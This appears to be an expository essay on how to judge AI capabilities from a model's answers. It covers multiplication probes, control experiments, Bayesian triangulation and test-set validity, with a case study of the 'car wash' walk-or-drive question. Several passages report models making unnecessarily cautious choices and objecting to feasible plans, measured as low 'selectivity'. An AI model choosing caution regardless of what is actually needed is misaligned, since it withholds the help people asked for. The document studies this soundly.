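A judge who has several explanations for an answer can usually give the system another prompt. The best follow-up is one for which the explanations predict different answers. Even a hard question won't help the judge choose between them if they all predict that the system will get it right.

### After one correct product

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model can multiply. They ask a chatbot for 1,234 × 5,678, and it correctly replies 7,006,652. The model may have a general method for multiplying, or it may have recalled the product, because people often pick these digits for examples. It may also have guessed, or the system may have used a calculator that the user can't see.

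| Explanation | Fresh numbers, such as 4,738 × 6,291 | Two fifteen-digit numbers | The same question again | Tool log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Wrong | Wrong | Right | No calculator |
| Hidden calculator | Right | Right | Right | Calculator used |
| Luck | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No calculator |
| General method | Usually right | Right less often | Usually right | No calculator |

Asking the same question again tests only for luck, which is an unlikely explanation for a correct seven-digit answer. New numbers also test for recall. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model has probably never seen the product of 4,738 and 6,291, which is 29,806,758. If the chatbot gets it right, recall and luck become very unlikely, but it could still have used a calculator. To find out whether it used a calculator or a general method of its own, the user needs to try longer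 numbers or check the tool log.

It is better to try fresh four-digit numbers before fifteen-digit ones, even though both are fresh. Long multiplication takes 16 single-digit products for two four-digit numbers and 225 for two fifteen-digit ones, so a wrong answer to the longer problem could mean either that the model had no method or that its method failed partway through.

A model that multiplies without a calculator can become much less accurate as the numbers get longer. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 products to work out, with no tools and room for only a short answer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B was right 40 per cent of the time when both numbers had two digits and 2.6 per cent when both had three. A calculator would show no such decline. Larger models that can write out their working may cope with much longer numbers, so a user may have to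 go well beyond four digits to see a decline.

Wrong answers help too. When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, it was off by only 1.1 per cent on average. We would not expect a model that had only memorised 7,006,652 to come that close on new numbers, so a near miss is evidence against recall alone. The user should still try several new pairs, because *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier research found a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even with randomness switched off.

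A complete tool log would show which explanation is correct. But some products hide their tools, so an empty log from one of them is not evidence that the system used a general method.

### What each kind of follow-up can show

Repeating a prompt tests whether a correct answer was luck, but not whether the system recalled it. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that counting a question as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded inflated accuracy and made models harder to tell apart. A system that is right one time in five would pass that test 89 per cent of the time, so it is better to record the share of attempts that succeed.

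Rewording the prompt shows whether the answer depended on a particular phrase, but some rewordings are much harder than others, so a system that passes one may fail another. Jiang and Zhai (2026) found this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using questions about people standing in a line. Shuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Shuffling them and also turning sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2.

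Changing surface details, such as names or numbers, rules out recall of a particular question but not a habit that works only for questions of that type. Jiang and Zhai trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on ordering questions that used relations other than "in front of" and "behind". These versions scored 100 per cent on the relations they were trained on, but only 54.5 to 56.4 per cent on "in front of" and "behind" in the original wording, compared with 55.6 per cent before the training. New details can also add a separate difficulty, as Webb and colleagues argued about scrambled alphabets.

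Harder instances help separate a general method from a lookup table or a shallow rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a program that generates multiplication problems with one to fifteen digits. But harder problems also take more work. Most people who can multiply would make a mistake somewhere in the 225 single-digit products needed to multiply two fifteen-digit numbers, and that wouldn't show that they had never learned how.

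After a wrong answer, simpler component tasks are often more useful follow-ups. If a system fails on 4,738 × 6,291, the judge can ask for 8 × 9, then for 4,738 × 9, and then for the sum of four long numbers. A failure on one of these suggests which step went wrong, provided the system's method uses that step. If the system succeeds on all of them, it may still be unable to combine the steps.

A worked example in the prompt can reveal an ability that the plain question did not. In *Large Language Models* (2026), a model multiplied three pairs of numbers correctly when the prompt contained a worked method, but only one pair without it. Its two wrong answers were close. It gave 26,911 for 299 × 89 (correct answer 26,611) and 24,072 for 378 × 64 (correct answer 24,192). Like Lampinen's examples, the worked method may have taught the model the skill it was supposed to reveal. Giving the model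 more reasoning time is a cleaner test because it adds no information about how to multiply.

Asking the system what rule it used can expose a shortcut behind a correct answer, as it did with the ConceptARC puzzles. But the stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. The judge can check by applying the stated rule to a new case and comparing the result with the system's answer.

People with access to the weights can examine probabilities or internal activity. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that four openly available models add and subtract through separate pathways for each digit position, even those that encode a three-digit number as a single token. A table of memorised sums would not require such pathways. But information can be present in a network without determining its answer. Jiang and Zhai could read the correct answers to short ordering questions from Qwen3.5-9B's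 internal activity even though its replies were biased.

### Mitchell's six principles

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to choose tests for subjects that cannot explain themselves. Mitchell drew six principles from their work and published them in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 conference talk, explains them with cases.

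1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is in fact terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments for other ways of producing the same behaviour.
3. Invent new variations of the test to see whether success is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
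5. Consider performance and competence separately. Young infants don't search for a toy under a cloth. Jean Piaget concluded that they do not know it still exists, but later researchers suggested that they forget about it or cannot coordinate the search.
6. Analyse the types of failure, and welcome negative results. One study of GPT-4's errors found that it failed more often when the correct output was unusual text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent.

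Mitchell thinks control experiments may matter most and AI researchers largely neglect them. The classic case is Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission declared the ability genuine in 1904, partly because Hans could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. A horse that could calculate would have answered them correctly, but Hans failed. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face, and Pfungst concluded that Hans had been reading slight changes of expression to know when to stop. Someone testing a chatbot can similarly avoid hinting at the answer they hope for.

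Finding the right control can take years. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it back down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but not in the other. When they varied the bouncing, the infants seemed to prefer whichever puppet was paired with it. The original group's first author replied in 2015 that the climber's goal might have been unclear in the new scenes. A replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

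### Locating the missing ability

Burden and colleagues use *Bayesian triangulation* to work out which ability a system lacks when it fails a task that needs several. In their example, a simulated agent in a three-dimensional arena has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent needs to understand that a hidden object still exists (object permanence), remember which wall to go to, and navigate over ramps to get there.

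An invented example shows how results on other tasks can help explain a failure. Suppose that fetching a reward requires object permanence, memory and navigation, and that an agent is as likely to have each ability as to lack it. The agent passes a task 90 per cent of the time if it has every ability the task needs, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it fails to fetch the reward, the probability that it lacks any given one of the three abilities is 0.56. If it then passes one task that needs only memory and another that needs only navigation, the probability that it lacks object permanence rises to 0.78, while the probabilities for memory and navigation each fall to 0.16. The first probability rises without another test of object permanence because the two passes make the other explanations for the failure less likely.

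The full method deals with degrees of ability and with many tasks at once:

1. Describe each task by its demands, such as how far away the reward is.
2. Write *linking functions*, which are formulas that turn demands and abilities into a chance of success.
3. Start with no strong opinion about the agent's abilities, and use Bayes' rule to work out which levels of ability fit its record of successes and failures.
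4. Use the same formulas to predict how the agent will do on new tasks.

Burden and colleagues first applied this to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search an arena for rewards. Their linking functions for this competition were

navigation = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + side effect)

vision = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

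Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. "Behind" is 1 if the reward starts behind the agent, ½ if to one side and 0 if in front. The side effect allows for agents that favour left or right. An agent with a navigation ability of 2.5 and no such preference gets 0.5 for a reward 2.5 units in front of it and 0.22 for one the same distance behind.

The chance of success is the product of the two results, adjusted for random noise. Multiplying suits abilities that can't replace each other, since good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. When abilities can compensate for one another, an average fits better. Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1. Averaging these gives a margin of 1 and a 73 per cent chance of success, but if the weakest ability determines the outcome, the margin is −1 and the chance is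 27 per cent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with an adjustable setting that ranges from averaging the margins to using only the lowest one.

The 68 agents had each attempted 69 simple tasks, from which Burden and colleagues estimated their navigation and vision but not object permanence. Agents with similar scores could have very different profiles. Cocel succeeded 36 per cent of the time and ocorcoll-AI 39 per cent, but cocel's estimates were 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision, while ocorcoll-AI's were 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision. The navigation scale runs to 5.3 and the vision scale to 1.9. These estimates are quite uncertain, but for agents in the middle of the range, profiles predicted success on new tasks better than overall scores did.

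Since nobody knew the real abilities of those agents, Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a second study. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks, some requiring object permanence and others used as controls. The other team tried to work out the agents' abilities from the results alone. It described about 75 per cent of them correctly, and did especially well with agents that had object permanence but a specific weakness, such as trouble avoiding lava.

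It did not catch the two "fraudsters", which went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This rule fails in tasks adapted from an experiment on chicks. The lights go out while the reward is rolling, the reward ends up behind a screen to one side, and an agent that heads for where it last saw the reward falls into lava. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks tested object permanence in this way, so the fraudsters succeeded 99 and 94 per cent of the time and looked like very capable agents. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight, and a judge with only a few prompts should start with them.

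Triangulation also depends on listing the right explanations. Another invented agent had object permanence only in tasks involving cups. The second team's formulas did not include the type of task, so their results indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and had difficulty with platforms.

Triangulation also cannot separate abilities that the tasks always require together. Prunty and colleagues rated about 19,500 benchmark questions for 18 abilities to profile six AI systems. After dropping two abilities because their two AI raters disagreed about them, they merged the remaining 16 into eight groups, since questions that required one ability in a group tended to require the others too.

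### One rule at many sizes

Jiang and Zhai keep the rule the same and increase the size of the problem. In their *competence-based evaluation*, a model counts as competent only if it answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. Their questions are about the order of people in a line. For a line of four, the prompt gives three facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They double the length of the line up to 1,024 people and ask 200 questions at each length in two equivalent wordings.

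| Model | Original wording | Equivalent wording | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% |

No model met the criterion. GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97.0 per cent of the time with four people but 56.8 per cent with 1,024. It also did much worse when the questions used "left" and "right". On the original wording of those questions, it answered "yes" 78 per cent of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

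GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these tests and the Qwen models used none. Reasoning makes a large difference on this task. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 77.1 per cent in the original wording without reasoning and 99.9 per cent at high effort. In a separate test with a line of 2,048 people, the model scored 94.0 per cent at high effort in the original wording but 65.0 per cent in the equivalent one. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented those questions, so the length of the line may not fully explain the results.

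A model can also answer from a single sentence without working out the rest of the line, because the person at the front appears in only one fact, which places them ahead of their neighbour. A model that fails with 1,024 people may therefore have failed because it didn't find that sentence.

Taken literally, the criterion is too strict for people. Jiang and Zhai did not test any, but anyone who has to read 1,023 shuffled sentences will sometimes lose their place. Someone who makes one mistake per thousand questions on average has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in the next thousand, and would then count as unable to put people in order. That conflicts with Chomsky's idea of competence, which Jiang and Zhai adapt. They do warn that a model that fails the test may still have useful reasoning ability.

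Lapses explain failures on short lines less convincingly. Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer to both wordings 95.0 per cent of the time with four people in line, but only 79.0 per cent of the time with eight, though most adults could solve the eight-person version with a pencil. A fairer criterion would let the model write out its reasoning and would set a tolerance and a range, such as getting 95 per cent of pairs right in lines of up to 128 people. GPT-5.4 would probably meet this criterion at medium effort.

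### When to build a test set

Testing by hand works well when the explanations disagree about a few particular prompts. It is a poor way to measure how often a system succeeds. Someone who chooses each prompt after seeing the last answer can continue until the system fails, or stop as soon as it succeeds. Once the remaining question is how often, or somebody wants to compare models or rely on the result, it is time to choose the questions in advance. For multiplication, a judge could do this:

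1. Write a program that draws random numbers, and use it to produce twenty pairs at each of several lengths.
2. Decide on the wording, tools, reasoning time and marking before seeing any answers.
3. Give the questions to a calculator and to a program that always outputs the same number. If the calculator doesn't score 100 per cent and the program close to zero, something is wrong with the test.
4. Run the model, count the correct answers at each length, and read the wrong ones.
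5. Draw new numbers for the next model.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also recommends checking the test before blaming the model, because its authors had found defects in their own test equipment. Generating questions with new numbers also prevents a problem that *Beyond Accuracy* describes. A fixed set of questions stops being informative once the best models can answer nearly all of them, but someone can make a program produce harder ones by changing a single number.

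A well-made test set can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to check. *Content validity* requires the questions to cover every important part of the ability. Bolton and colleagues found that models did better on products that need no carrying, such as 40 × 22, so a set made up of those would overstate a model's ability. The scores should also agree with other tests of the same ability (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). If a multiplication test ranked models exactly as a film quiz did, it would be hard to argue that it measured multiplication in particular.

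This is a problem with language models because larger ones tend to be better at everything. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions, on subjects from logic to film recommendations. In a standard factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Other researchers had called a similar factor "artificial general ability", but Kearns argues it mainly reflects model size.

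Kearns's own analysis accounts for size and puts the scores on a different mathematical scale. It found three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. An analysis that changed the scale but ignored size found almost the same three, so the new scale was probably the main reason the single factor broke up. The abilities that a set of scores appears to reveal therefore depend partly on the statistical method. Kearns's version predicted scores on sets of questions left out of the analysis with a lower average error than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

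Kearns acknowledges the analysis cannot show that any of these factors causes the scores. The questions were also contrived and mostly unlike real work. A model could pass a test set of bare multiplications and still get an invoice wrong by multiplying the wrong two numbers.

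## A worked case: walking or driving to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk, which would leave the car at home. The post spread quickly, and Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, counted 943 comments on the forum Hacker News alone. Researchers have since put versions of the question to dozens of models, so there is now enough evidence to check what people concluded from the first four answers.

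### The claim and its rivals

According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, people on social media were mostly either sceptics, who took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, or defenders, who blamed the question for being unclear. The sceptics' claim is too vague to test. A narrower version is that these assistants cannot act on an unstated requirement when a prominent detail favours the other choice. Here the requirement is that the car must be at the car wash, and the prominent detail is the short distance.

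There were at least five other explanations for "walk":

- The assistants were unlucky, and would usually have said drive.
- They misread the question. In a poll by the software company Opper, one model acknowledged that the car might have to be there, assumed that the user only wanted to walk over and buy a wash, and said walk.
- Hidden instructions, or saved memories about the user, changed the answer.
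- They did too little reasoning. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the failing models were typically small ones or ones with "thinking" switched off.
- They could work out that the car had to be there, but a habit of recommending walking for short trips prevailed. If so, a different prompt should bring out the right answer.

### Asking again

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model once and then ten more times, with no hidden instructions. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give their reasoning. The first time, 11 said drive and 42 said walk. Thirty-two of those 42 also said walk in all ten repeats, so bad luck is a poor explanation for most of the failures. It does explain a few, such as that of GLM-4.7, which was wrong the first time but right in six of the ten repeats.

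Some of the successes were lucky too. Only five models were right ten times out of ten: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive" and then answered "walk" ten times in a row, with nearly the same reasoning throughout. It argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that a short walk may therefore pollute more than a short drive. Anyone who read only the word "drive" would have credited Sonar with noticing that the car has to be at the car wash, which its explanation never mentioned.

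Wunderlich, in *About the AI Roundtable*, suggests that saved memories and personal settings may have affected the early screenshots. That is possible, but most models still failed the repeated test, which had neither. The amount of reasoning is a better explanation for some of the failures. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But reasoning was not enough by itself, since Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right and Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice.

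The survey firm Rapidata gave the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent said drive. The rest are much more likely to have answered in a hurry than to be unable to work out that a car wash needs a car, so one "walk" doesn't show that the ability is missing. The survey asked each person only once, so it can't show how many would have made the mistake again. The five best models each got ten out of ten, but this doesn't quite show that they are more reliable than the average person, because a model that is right 70 per cent of the time could also get that score.

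### Changing the prompt

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero out of ten in Wunderlich's test. Jo used the same model to find out which additions to the prompt would help, placing the car wash 100 metres away and running 20 attempts under each condition. One addition was a role, which told the model it was an expert adviser and should consider all relevant factors. Another was facts about the user, including that she was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The last main addition was STAR, a method from job-interview coaching, in which the model states the situation, task, action and result in that order.

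| Added to the question | Said drive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and background on the errand | 20 of 20 |

These results are hard to explain if the model lacked the relevant knowledge. STAR prompts the model to identify what needs to be accomplished but doesn't mention cars, so the model must have supplied the requirement itself. Wunderlich had concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible to" models that never said drive, but it was accessible to Sonnet 4.5.

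The defenders' claim that the question was unclear explains the failure only a little better. If the model had failed because it interpreted the question as placing the car already at the car wash, adding that the car was in the driveway should have fixed this, but the model still recommended walking 14 times out of 20. Longer answers don't explain the improvement either, since the role alone produced longer answers but no correct ones.

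Jo attributes the improvement to the step in which the model writes down the task. The written task was mainly about the car in all 17 successes, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in all three failures. The explanation is plausible because a model continues from what it has already written. But a model that was already likely to answer "drive" would also be more likely to write about the car, so the pattern doesn't prove that the written task caused the answer.

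When Jo replied to the wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of the cases where the original prompt had no additions. As Jo acknowledges, that reply is a strong hint. It points to the requirement that the car be at the car wash, so the corrections are weak evidence that the model would have found its mistake unaided.

A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model's answer was "drive" in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the same STAR instructions inside the more than 60-line prompt of a working interview-coaching product. There, the answer was "drive" in 0 of 20 attempts with one user's profile and 6 of 20 with another's.

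Jo's explanation is that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, it opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked out that the car had to be driven there, and finished by advising the user to drive. That response fits the explanation well but was not typical, since none of the responses in the 20 attempts that scored zero mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, and Jo didn't remove the instructions one at a time to see which caused the failures.

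Hidden instructions are therefore a better explanation than they seemed after Wunderlich's test. A model can say "walk" without them, but they can also cause a model to say it when it otherwise would not. The four original assistants were finished products, so their hidden instructions may have contributed to their answers.

### Right answers that ignore the car

The tests so far counted every "drive" as a success. That is reasonable for someone who wants a clean car, but a model can answer "drive" without taking the car wash into account. Opper's *I want to wash my car* put the car wash 8,500 metres away, and 44 of 46 votes were for driving. Some of the models explained only that it was a long way to walk, which they would presumably also have said about a library at that distance.

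Jo's results have the same gap. STAR may have led Sonnet 4.5 to account for the car, or it may have made the model more likely to recommend driving whatever the errand. Telling these apart requires a question whose right answer is to walk. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need to bring the car.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built their research around this comparison. They began with seven models whose weights are openly published, which let them read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. They placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop, where the best answer really does depend on distance. Their score was

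log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive", and zero means that they are equally probable. At a score of 2.3, "walk" is ten times as probable as "drive".

In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). Changing the errand from coffee to a car wash lowered the scores by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The need for the car therefore had an effect, but the models combined it with the distance. If it had settled the matter, the car wash score would have been negative at every distance, and moving the car wash would have made no difference. The table shows five of the seven models.

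| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average effect of the car wash | Shortest tested distance at which "drive" wins for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

At 100 metres, GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving, and it did so in all six wordings of the question. Someone who had asked only that question would have concluded that this model understood the requirement and the others did not. But the requirement affected GPT-OSS-120B about as much as it affected GPT-OSS-20B, and far less than it affected Qwen3-4B. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because it had only a weak preference for walking, even when the errand was to get coffee 10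 metres away.

Comparisons of these effect sizes across models are only approximate, because some models give more extreme probabilities about everything. GPT-OSS-120B may still have understood the requirement. If it allowed a small chance that the user only wanted to visit the car wash, distance would matter a little, but the model would still favour "drive" at every distance. This explanation doesn't fit the other six models, which favoured walking at 100 metres.

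Li and colleagues also measured the models' immediate answers, with no written reasoning allowed. In Wunderlich's test, which required reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten attempts. The model's preference was so weak either way that a change in format could easily have tipped the answer. A user could not predict how this model would answer from either result alone.

### One hundred pairs

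Users can't see the probabilities of most commercial models, so Li and colleagues also wrote a test that needs only ordinary answers. It has 100 *minimal pairs*. Each pair is two versions of an everyday question that differ in one fact, and that difference changes the correct answer. One pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which changes the answer because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch.

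Five people judged each version independently. Li and colleagues included a pair only if, for each version, at least four of the five preferred the same action, and two further checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate pairs, 100 passed. They set the selection rule before giving any model the questions. In July 2026, they asked each of ten models every question seven times.

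They call the action that satisfies the requirement the constraint-heavy one. It is usually the more cautious choice, such as taking the car. Their main measure is *selectivity*:

selectivity = P(cautious choice when the requirement applies) − P(cautious choice when it does not)

A model that always chose correctly would score 1, and one that always chose the cautious option would score 0, even though it would get every question right in a test made up only of car washes. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.82 (1.00 − 0.18), and GPT-5.4 scores 0.61 (0.92 − 0.31).

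| | Cautious when the requirement applies | Cautious when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| A program that is always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If Li and colleagues had asked only the questions where the requirement applies, Opus 4.6 would have ranked first of the ten models, with a perfect score. Its average accuracy across both versions, with and without the requirement, is 91 per cent, which puts it fourth. All ten models scored higher on the questions with the requirement than on both versions together, because each made the cautious choice unnecessarily more often than it missed a real requirement.

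The pairs also give an idea of how much we can infer from a single right answer. GPT-5.4 usually chose correctly in 92 of the 100 scenarios when the requirement applied. In 29 of those 92, it usually made the same choice after Li and colleagues removed the requirement. So in nearly a third of the scenarios it usually got right, its choice did not depend on the requirement that made it correct. The figure was 19 of 100 for Opus 4.6 and 39 of 80, or about half, for Llama 4 Scout.

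Unnecessary caution is a milder mistake than missing a requirement. Driving to collect a lamp is wasteful but still gets the lamp home, whereas walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. A model might also detect that a lamp is easy to carry and recommend driving anyway. Low selectivity is therefore good evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the requirement, but weaker evidence that the model failed to detect the difference. The human score is also probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

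The failure at the car wash carries over mainly to questions with the same kind of requirement. Li and colleagues sorted the requirements into five kinds, and 16 of the 100 pairs had the car wash's kind, in which an object has to be at the destination. When the requirement applied, the models chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on these pairs and between 92 and 100 per cent on the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 was right 47 per cent of the time on questions like the car wash and 100 per cent on each of the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models said drive only 46 per cent of the time on average.

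A "walk" from GPT-5.4 was therefore good evidence that it would fail when some other object had to be brought along, but poor evidence that it would fail when, say, a shop was closed or a tool was wrong for the job. Li and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it used only 16 scenarios, but errors were concentrated in the same way when they gave 14 models a looser set of questions.

### Fixes that may not be fixes

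Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. The last two resemble STAR. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement in selectivity, a small gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. When GPT-5.4 was told to list the conditions, it missed requirements about as often as before and made more unnecessarily cautious choices.

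This seems to conflict with Jo's 17 out of 20. The format may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues told the models to put their choice on the first line, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning before it, and Jo's follow-up suggests that answering first can undo the benefit of reasoning. Li and colleagues also didn't test STAR, and they didn't test any of the three instructions on Sonnet 4.5. It is still unknown whether Sonnet 4.5 could say "walk" to somebody buying a gift card when using STAR.

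Marking can create a similar problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark some of the answers. When its instructions included the requirement from the first version of each pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tests the same weakness with 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each includes numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. A model succeeds only if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the questions to make a strong model fail, so these figures don't show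 how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

They conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but the numbers suppress it. To check, they returned to cases in which four of the models had noticed the impossibility and complied anyway. When they removed the misleading context and asked about the underlying fact, each of the four models gave a sound answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This confirms that the models had the knowledge in those cases, but the models had already shown that by noticing the problem. The result is much weaker evidence about the cases in which a model never raised an objection, which made up 31 per cent of Opus 4.7's responses and about 60 per cent of some other models'.

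Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check feasibility first greatly increased the success rate. But all their questions contained an impossibility, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. Adding feasible versions of the same plans, with a ladle in place of the slotted spoon, would show whether the instruction made the models better at detecting impossible plans or only more likely to object.

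### When the question becomes famous

Newer models do well on the original question. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 all said drive and explained that the car had to be there. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did the same in Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*. These are single answers, which can be misleading on this question. GPT-5.5 said drive in a poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, and walk in another Opper poll, while Grok 4.3 did the reverse.

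Even a model that answers "drive" every time is now harder to judge than in early February 2026. Thousands of people have since discussed the question online, usually giving the answer. A model can learn the answer in training, and a system with a search engine can look it up. In Wunderlich's test, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered "drive" four times out of ten and justified it with an argument about calories and emissions. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, it answered "drive" because the car had to be there, identified the question as the "car wash test", and cited web pages about it. Sonar Pro may have become better at noticing unstated requirements, but this answer isn't evidence of that, because it had found the solution.

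Recall usually leaves fewer traces. Fable 5 called the question "a classic trick question", which might suggest that it had seen the question before, but a model can also recognise a trick from the wording alone. Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the Mastodon post, also called it a bit of a trick question.

Some invented figures illustrate how much publishing a question can weaken the evidence from a model's answer. Suppose that a model with the ability says "drive" 90 per cent of the time, a model without it says "drive" 10 per cent of the time, and a judge starts with even odds that the model has the ability. Before the question was published, "drive" would have raised the judge's belief in the ability to 0.9. Now suppose that either kind of model has a 60 per cent chance of having learned the answer. The model with the ability then says "drive" 96 per cent of the time (0.6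 + 0.4 × 0.9) and the model without it 64 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.5, so "drive" raises the judge's belief only to 0.6.

A response of "walk" still lowers the belief to 0.1, because only a model that has not learned the answer would respond that way. A famous question can therefore still reveal a failure long after a correct answer has stopped being good evidence of ability.

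Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM that people could no longer reproduce the failure with the published example because "it's been learned." Opper's polls show that this was too sweeping, since GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and others still answered "walk". But a model that answers correctly may have memorised the example, so a better test keeps the structure of the question and changes everything else. A user could say that it is pouring, the dog hates getting wet and the vet is across the road, then ask whether to take the dog or leave it at home. In one version the dog needs a vaccination, and in the other the user is only collecting its tablets. Having memorised "drive" doesn't help with either version, and a model that always recommends taking the dog will fail the second.

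### The verdict on "walk"

The four answers were a fair sample of how chat models responded to that question in February 2026. They were weak evidence that the models could not act on unstated requirements, and for at least one model that conclusion was false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 31 attempts at the plain question, 11 in Wunderlich's test and 20 in Jo's. Yet in 71 of 100 scenarios in Li and colleagues' pairs, it usually made the cautious choice when an unstated requirement applied and usually dropped it when the requirement was gone. It could not have done that by ignoring such requirements or by always being cautious.

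The failure was still real, and neither bad luck nor an unclear question explains most of it. The strongest conclusion the evidence supports is that many models of early 2026 could use unstated requirements but did so unreliably, especially when the person had to bring an object and a short distance made walking attractive. Even that is partly a guess for the four assistants in the post. Nobody recorded their versions or hidden instructions, so nobody can now run the follow-up prompts on the same systems.
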